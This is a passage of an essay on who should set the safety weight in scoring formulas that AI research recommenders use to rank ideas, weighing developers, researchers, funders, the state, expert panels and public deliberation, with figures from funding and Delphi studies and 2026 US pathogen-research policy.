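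Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) argues that society should choose research priorities. In what he calls "well-ordered science", representatives of different points of view first learn from experts what various lines of research could achieve. They then revise their wishes in light of what they have learned and of one another's needs, and agree on an agenda. Kitcher rejects a simple vote because people may not know what is possible. Real institutions don't have to hold this ideal discussion, but they should support the research that its participants would have agreed on.

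A weakness of this ideal is that nobody can observe the imaginary discussion. A minister who wants to cut a project and a scientist who wants to save it can each say that well-informed citizens would agree with them.

The two views conflict less when applied to separate parts of a score. In the formula $S = I - wR$, the impact $I$ and the risk $R$ are predictions, whereas the weight $w$ expresses how much benefit people should give up for safety. Polanyi's argument is strongest for $I$, since scientists who know a subject are the most likely to notice a promising gap in it. It has little bearing on $w$, because most of the people in danger are not among those scientists. Kitcher's argument is strongest for $w$, since expertise in virology, for example, doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many strangers to endanger for a cure. Tomašev and colleagues also observe, in their work on economies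 of AI researchers, that not all outcomes are commensurable or reducible to economic value.

It is harder to say who should determine the risk, $R$. Specialists should estimate the chance that a virus escapes, but deciding whether $R$ should include lost jobs as well as deaths is partly a matter of values.

Polanyi's system for solving the puzzle works because many people look at the table independently. If they all take their next piece from one recommender's ranked list, the private company that runs it becomes the director he wanted to avoid, whoever sets the safety weight.

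### Five candidates

| Who sets the weight | What it knows | What it gains | Whom it answers to | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the system scores ideas and how people use it | Sales and, in an AI company, faster research | Owners, customers and courts | Lowering the weight to keep users |
| Researcher | The details of the experiment | Papers, grants and promotion | Employer, funder and colleagues | Seeing the danger and going ahead |
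| Funder | The competing proposals and their combined risk | Credit for successful projects | Government or donors | Treating safety as paperwork |
| State | Intelligence about threats | Public safety and political credit | Voters and courts | Writing vague or political rules |
| Panel | Its members' expertise or values | Little | Whoever appointed it | Accepting the organiser's framing |

The developer will always have some influence over the weights, because it has to turn any rule into code. But a company that makes its system more cautious bears all the lost revenue if customers leave, while the benefit goes to everyone. An AI company that uses a recommender to plan its own research has a second conflict of interest, since the ideas with the highest predicted impact may be the ones that make its next model more capable.

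Researchers are the best source for many facts about $R$, including what materials they will use and what they would do if the experiment went wrong. But the review of attack agents is a strong reason not to let them set $w$ alone. A reward learned from one researcher's preferences would have the same problem, because it would reproduce that person's tolerance for risks to other people.

Unlike either of them, a funder can add up the risks of many projects and keep the total within a budget. It can also enforce its decisions by refusing to pay. However, its judgements are less reliable than its procedures suggest. Across four British funding calls with 2,267 applications, Thelwall and colleagues found that two reviewers' scores for the same application had an average correlation of only 0.24. Funding panel members agreed more, at 0.38, but they had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments.

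Averaging helps with this kind of disagreement. If two reviewers' scores correlate at $r$, the average scores of two separate groups of $k$ reviewers should correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.24$, the average assessments of two groups of three would correlate at 0.49, and those of two groups of ten at 0.76. So a funder that wanted a stable risk estimate would need several assessments of each serious case. But larger groups don't correct a bias that all their members share.

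Some funders have begun to use AI in the first round of screening. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to find proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the rejections. In the British study, the best model's average scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' averages, enough to make it a plausible aid at this stage. But the researchers gave the model only the sections on vision and approach, because they had not received the section on ethics. A funder that screened proposals this way could give safety no weight in the first decision without anyone having decided to do so.

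Only the state can legitimately forbid an experiment to everyone in a country, including people who would rather not cooperate. It also has information that others lack. Under the US government's 2026 policy, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can contribute to the review body's assessments. So far, though, the US ban applies only to federally funded work, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

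Critics doubt that the definitions are clear enough. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal preparedness office, calls the new policy a "single, clear standard". But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long advocated stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. In the same article, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall says that the policy aims to chill all research on infectious disease.

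If she is right, the ban could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that restricting carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. A government might also use safety powers to reward or punish particular scientists. *Trump pushes for more control over NIH research dollars*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a possible executive order on research money as the latest apparent attempt to censor science. A minister who could change a safety weight overnight could abuse it in the same way.

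A panel's main advantage is that it has the least to gain from any particular ranking. Its weakness is that someone else appoints it and writes its questions. The American review body will consist of officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to ethics, who must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not reserve a seat for an ordinary member of the public, and it encourages but does not require research institutions to include local residents on their own committees. A bill in the US Congress would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. A permanent board could gain experience, but it might also grow close to the scientists it reviews.

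### What experts can agree on

A panel of experts could help to set the weights if its members agreed about risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to find out how far experts agree. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. It covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

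The experts largely agreed about who should deal with these risks. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They gave the public only 2 or 3, although they considered it among the most vulnerable groups. One participant argued that the public lacks the power to reduce the risks, so holding it responsible would misplace the blame.

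This is a good reason to require developers to build safeguards, but it doesn't follow that they should choose the weight. A company can have a duty to make its product safe without having the right to decide how much danger strangers should accept.

The experts agreed much less about priorities. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and no other risk was listed more often. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have appeared on $3/24 = 12.5\%$ of the lists, so the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The five risks rated most severe were also nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

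The experts also agreed more often at the extremes of the scale. They reached the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time when their median rating of a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". A similar panel of experts might therefore agree on a short list of intolerable experiments but not on how to rank the many moderate risks below it.

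Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that it is about values and more data would not resolve it. The same is probably true of a safety weight. The study did not ask anyone how much promising research to give up. On its scale, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy, and comparing these harms was left to each expert. Someone who cared most about deaths and someone who cared most about democracy could give the same rating for different reasons.

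The participants were not a random sample of experts. Many had volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. People who choose to study a risk may also worry about it more than others do, so a panel recruited the same way could set a higher safety weight than the wider profession would.

### What the public can decide

Public bodies already consult citizens about research rules. Before drafting a new biosafety policy in 2026, the US National Institutes of Health held six regional listening sessions and accepted comments online, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). It then invited comments on the draft until 19 October. Such consultations can reveal problems that officials have missed, but participants are self-selected and the agency still makes the decision.

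A trial in 2023 gave the public a more direct role. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a small model to follow them. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The new model performed about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes.

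The trial shows that a company can turn public votes into a working system without making it less capable. However, the participants mostly agreed on general statements, such as that an AI should be impartial. Some of the statements that conflicted were about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, which is close to the choice a safety weight involves. The average participant voted on only a small fraction of the statements, and Anthropic controlled the wording, the training and the decision to use the result.

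To set a weight, organisers would have to ask about trade-offs. They might describe a research project that would probably bring a treatment forward by a year, then ask participants what chance of a deadly outbreak they would accept in exchange. Kitcher's ideal suggests that participants should first hear from specialists, patients and people who live near the laboratory. This would take days, so the group would have to be small. Choosing its members at random would be fairer than asking for volunteers.

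The method of combining people's answers could matter as much as the answers. Suppose five people choose safety weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 5. The mean is 1.32 and the median is 0.5. In the earlier three-idea example, a weight of 1.32 puts the protective idea, C, first, while a weight of 0.5 puts the riskiest idea, A, first. The median is harder to manipulate, because the fifth person could ask for 500 instead of 5 without changing it. But it also doesn't reflect how strongly that person feels, and they may face more of the risk than the others, for example because they live next to the laboratory.

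### A layered arrangement

Since each candidate has a different weakness, it makes sense to divide the job among them. The state would forbid a few experiments after public deliberation. Funders would set a safety weight for the projects they pay for. Researchers would apply their own preferences within those bounds, and the developer would implement and publish the settings.

Suppose a recommender has the three ideas from the earlier example and a fourth, D, which would make a dangerous virus spread more easily and has a predicted impact of 15. The public limit removes D. The funder's weight of 0.5 gives A a score of 8, B 7.5 and C 6.5. The researcher may add up to one point for taste. If she adds a full point to B, it rises to 8.5 and comes first. If she adds it to C instead, C rises to 7.5 and still trails A. She can choose between ideas that are nearly equal, but she can't use her taste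 to bring back D or to cancel a large difference in risk.

C's position shows a flaw in that rule, since nobody else has an interest in stopping her from choosing a safer project. A better rule would treat the funder's weight as a minimum and let her raise it. At a weight of 1, C would lead with 8 points, followed by B with 7 and A with 6.

Publishing the settings would let outsiders check them. A developer could disclose the weight, the unit of risk, the categories of forbidden work, and how often experts overturn its decisions, while keeping the dangerous ideas secret. The American review body must similarly report on its recommendations every year without releasing sensitive information. Publication would also make it harder for a company to quietly reduce the weight before a product launch.

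Appeals would be useful because many of the ideas a screen removes will be harmless. Under the US government's 2024 policy, if a researcher disputed a committee's finding, the institution could ask the funding agency for outside technical advice, although this did not replace the committee's review. A recommender could similarly send a disputed idea to an expert who had not seen the original decision. The 2026 policy provides for reviews of urgent work within 30 days, which would also be a reasonable deadline for appeals.

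People who bear the risk also need a way to appeal, but they can't object to a recommendation they have never seen. A public advocate with access to the confidential records could appeal for them, for instance by challenging a weight that allowed too many risky projects in one city.

The main danger of dividing the job is that nobody feels responsible for the result. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which nobody performs a duty that many people share. A developer could assume that the funder will catch a dangerous project, while the funder assumes that the recommender has already removed it. To prevent this, each decision needs one named owner. For example, the funder would answer for the weight, and the developer for any error in applying it.

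The arrangement also fits public science better than AI companies. A company that pays for its own experiments would act as developer, researcher and funder at once, with no outside funder to set a minimum weight. Unless the law set one, only the public limits would constrain the company. The rules described here place hardly any such limits on capability research, so the research that matters most to AI safety would lack most of the layers.

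### When users can switch

A scientist who dislikes a safety term can look for a recommender without one. General-purpose models already predict citations nearly as well as specialised judges, so a substitute would be easy to build. The amount of protection lost depends on which scientists switch.

Suppose 100 laboratories use the same recommender. In ten of them, the highest-impact idea resembles A, with a risk of 4, and the next best resembles B, with a risk of 1. The other 90 have only harmless ideas. With a safety weight of 0.7, the ten laboratories choose B, and total risk falls from 40 to 10. If ten laboratories chosen at random then stop using the recommender, about one of them will go back to A, and total risk will rise to about 13. But if the ten that stop are the ones that switched from A to B, total risk returns to 40, even though 90% of laboratories still use the safer system.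 A high adoption rate would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

Researchers will be less tempted to switch systems if the safety term rarely affects harmless work. A ban on a few clearly described experiments would change nothing for most scientists. A broad screen would raise mostly false alarms and give many of the people affected good reason to switch. This is an argument for keeping the compulsory part short and precise.

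Controls are more robust when they don't depend on which recommender a researcher uses. A funder can apply the same risk assessment to every proposal, whichever program suggested it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences, which would stop some experiments even if a malicious user had planned them with an unrestricted model. According to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 letter asking lawmakers to require this screening.

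AI research has fewer checkpoints of this kind. An experiment on a new training method needs computing power, but a company with its own data centres doesn't have to order it from anyone. A competitor in another country might also set its safety weight to zero. A positive weight could still help by delaying a danger, but the benefit would be smaller and the commercial cost of caution higher.

### When everyone uses the same weight

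If the safer recommender became standard, a mistake in its weight would affect every project it ranks, not just those of one laboratory. The American suspension of dangerous biology research may be an example. 虎嗅网 reports that it stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that they remain suspended. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that the tuberculosis projects belong under the ban. If they are right, a broad definition held back work on one disease in many federally funded laboratories at once.

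Such an error would also be hard to notice. If every funder used a weight of 0.5, nobody could observe what a weight of 0.25 or 1 would have produced. A funder could address this by deliberately varying the weight. For example, it might use 0.5 for 80% of its money and 0.25 and 1 for 10% each, with the same absolute limits throughout. After a few years, experts who did not know which weight had applied could assess the finished projects. They would have to judge dangers and near misses, because catastrophes are too rare to compare.

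Thelwall and colleagues note that some funders already choose partly at random among proposals that pass an initial quality test. A funder could do the same among projects that pass a safety limit, so that a protective idea would still have some chance of support if its impact score were too low.

A common weight would need frequent revision too. The 2026 American policy calls for a review at least every four years. That may be reasonable for a definition of dangerous virus research, but it is too slow for a recommender whose underlying model might change several times a year. Each new model may estimate risk on a different scale, as the two OpenAI models did with the same biology preprints, so a weight that worked with one could be far too high or too low with the next. Whoever owns the weight should have to approve it again before the developer replaces the model.
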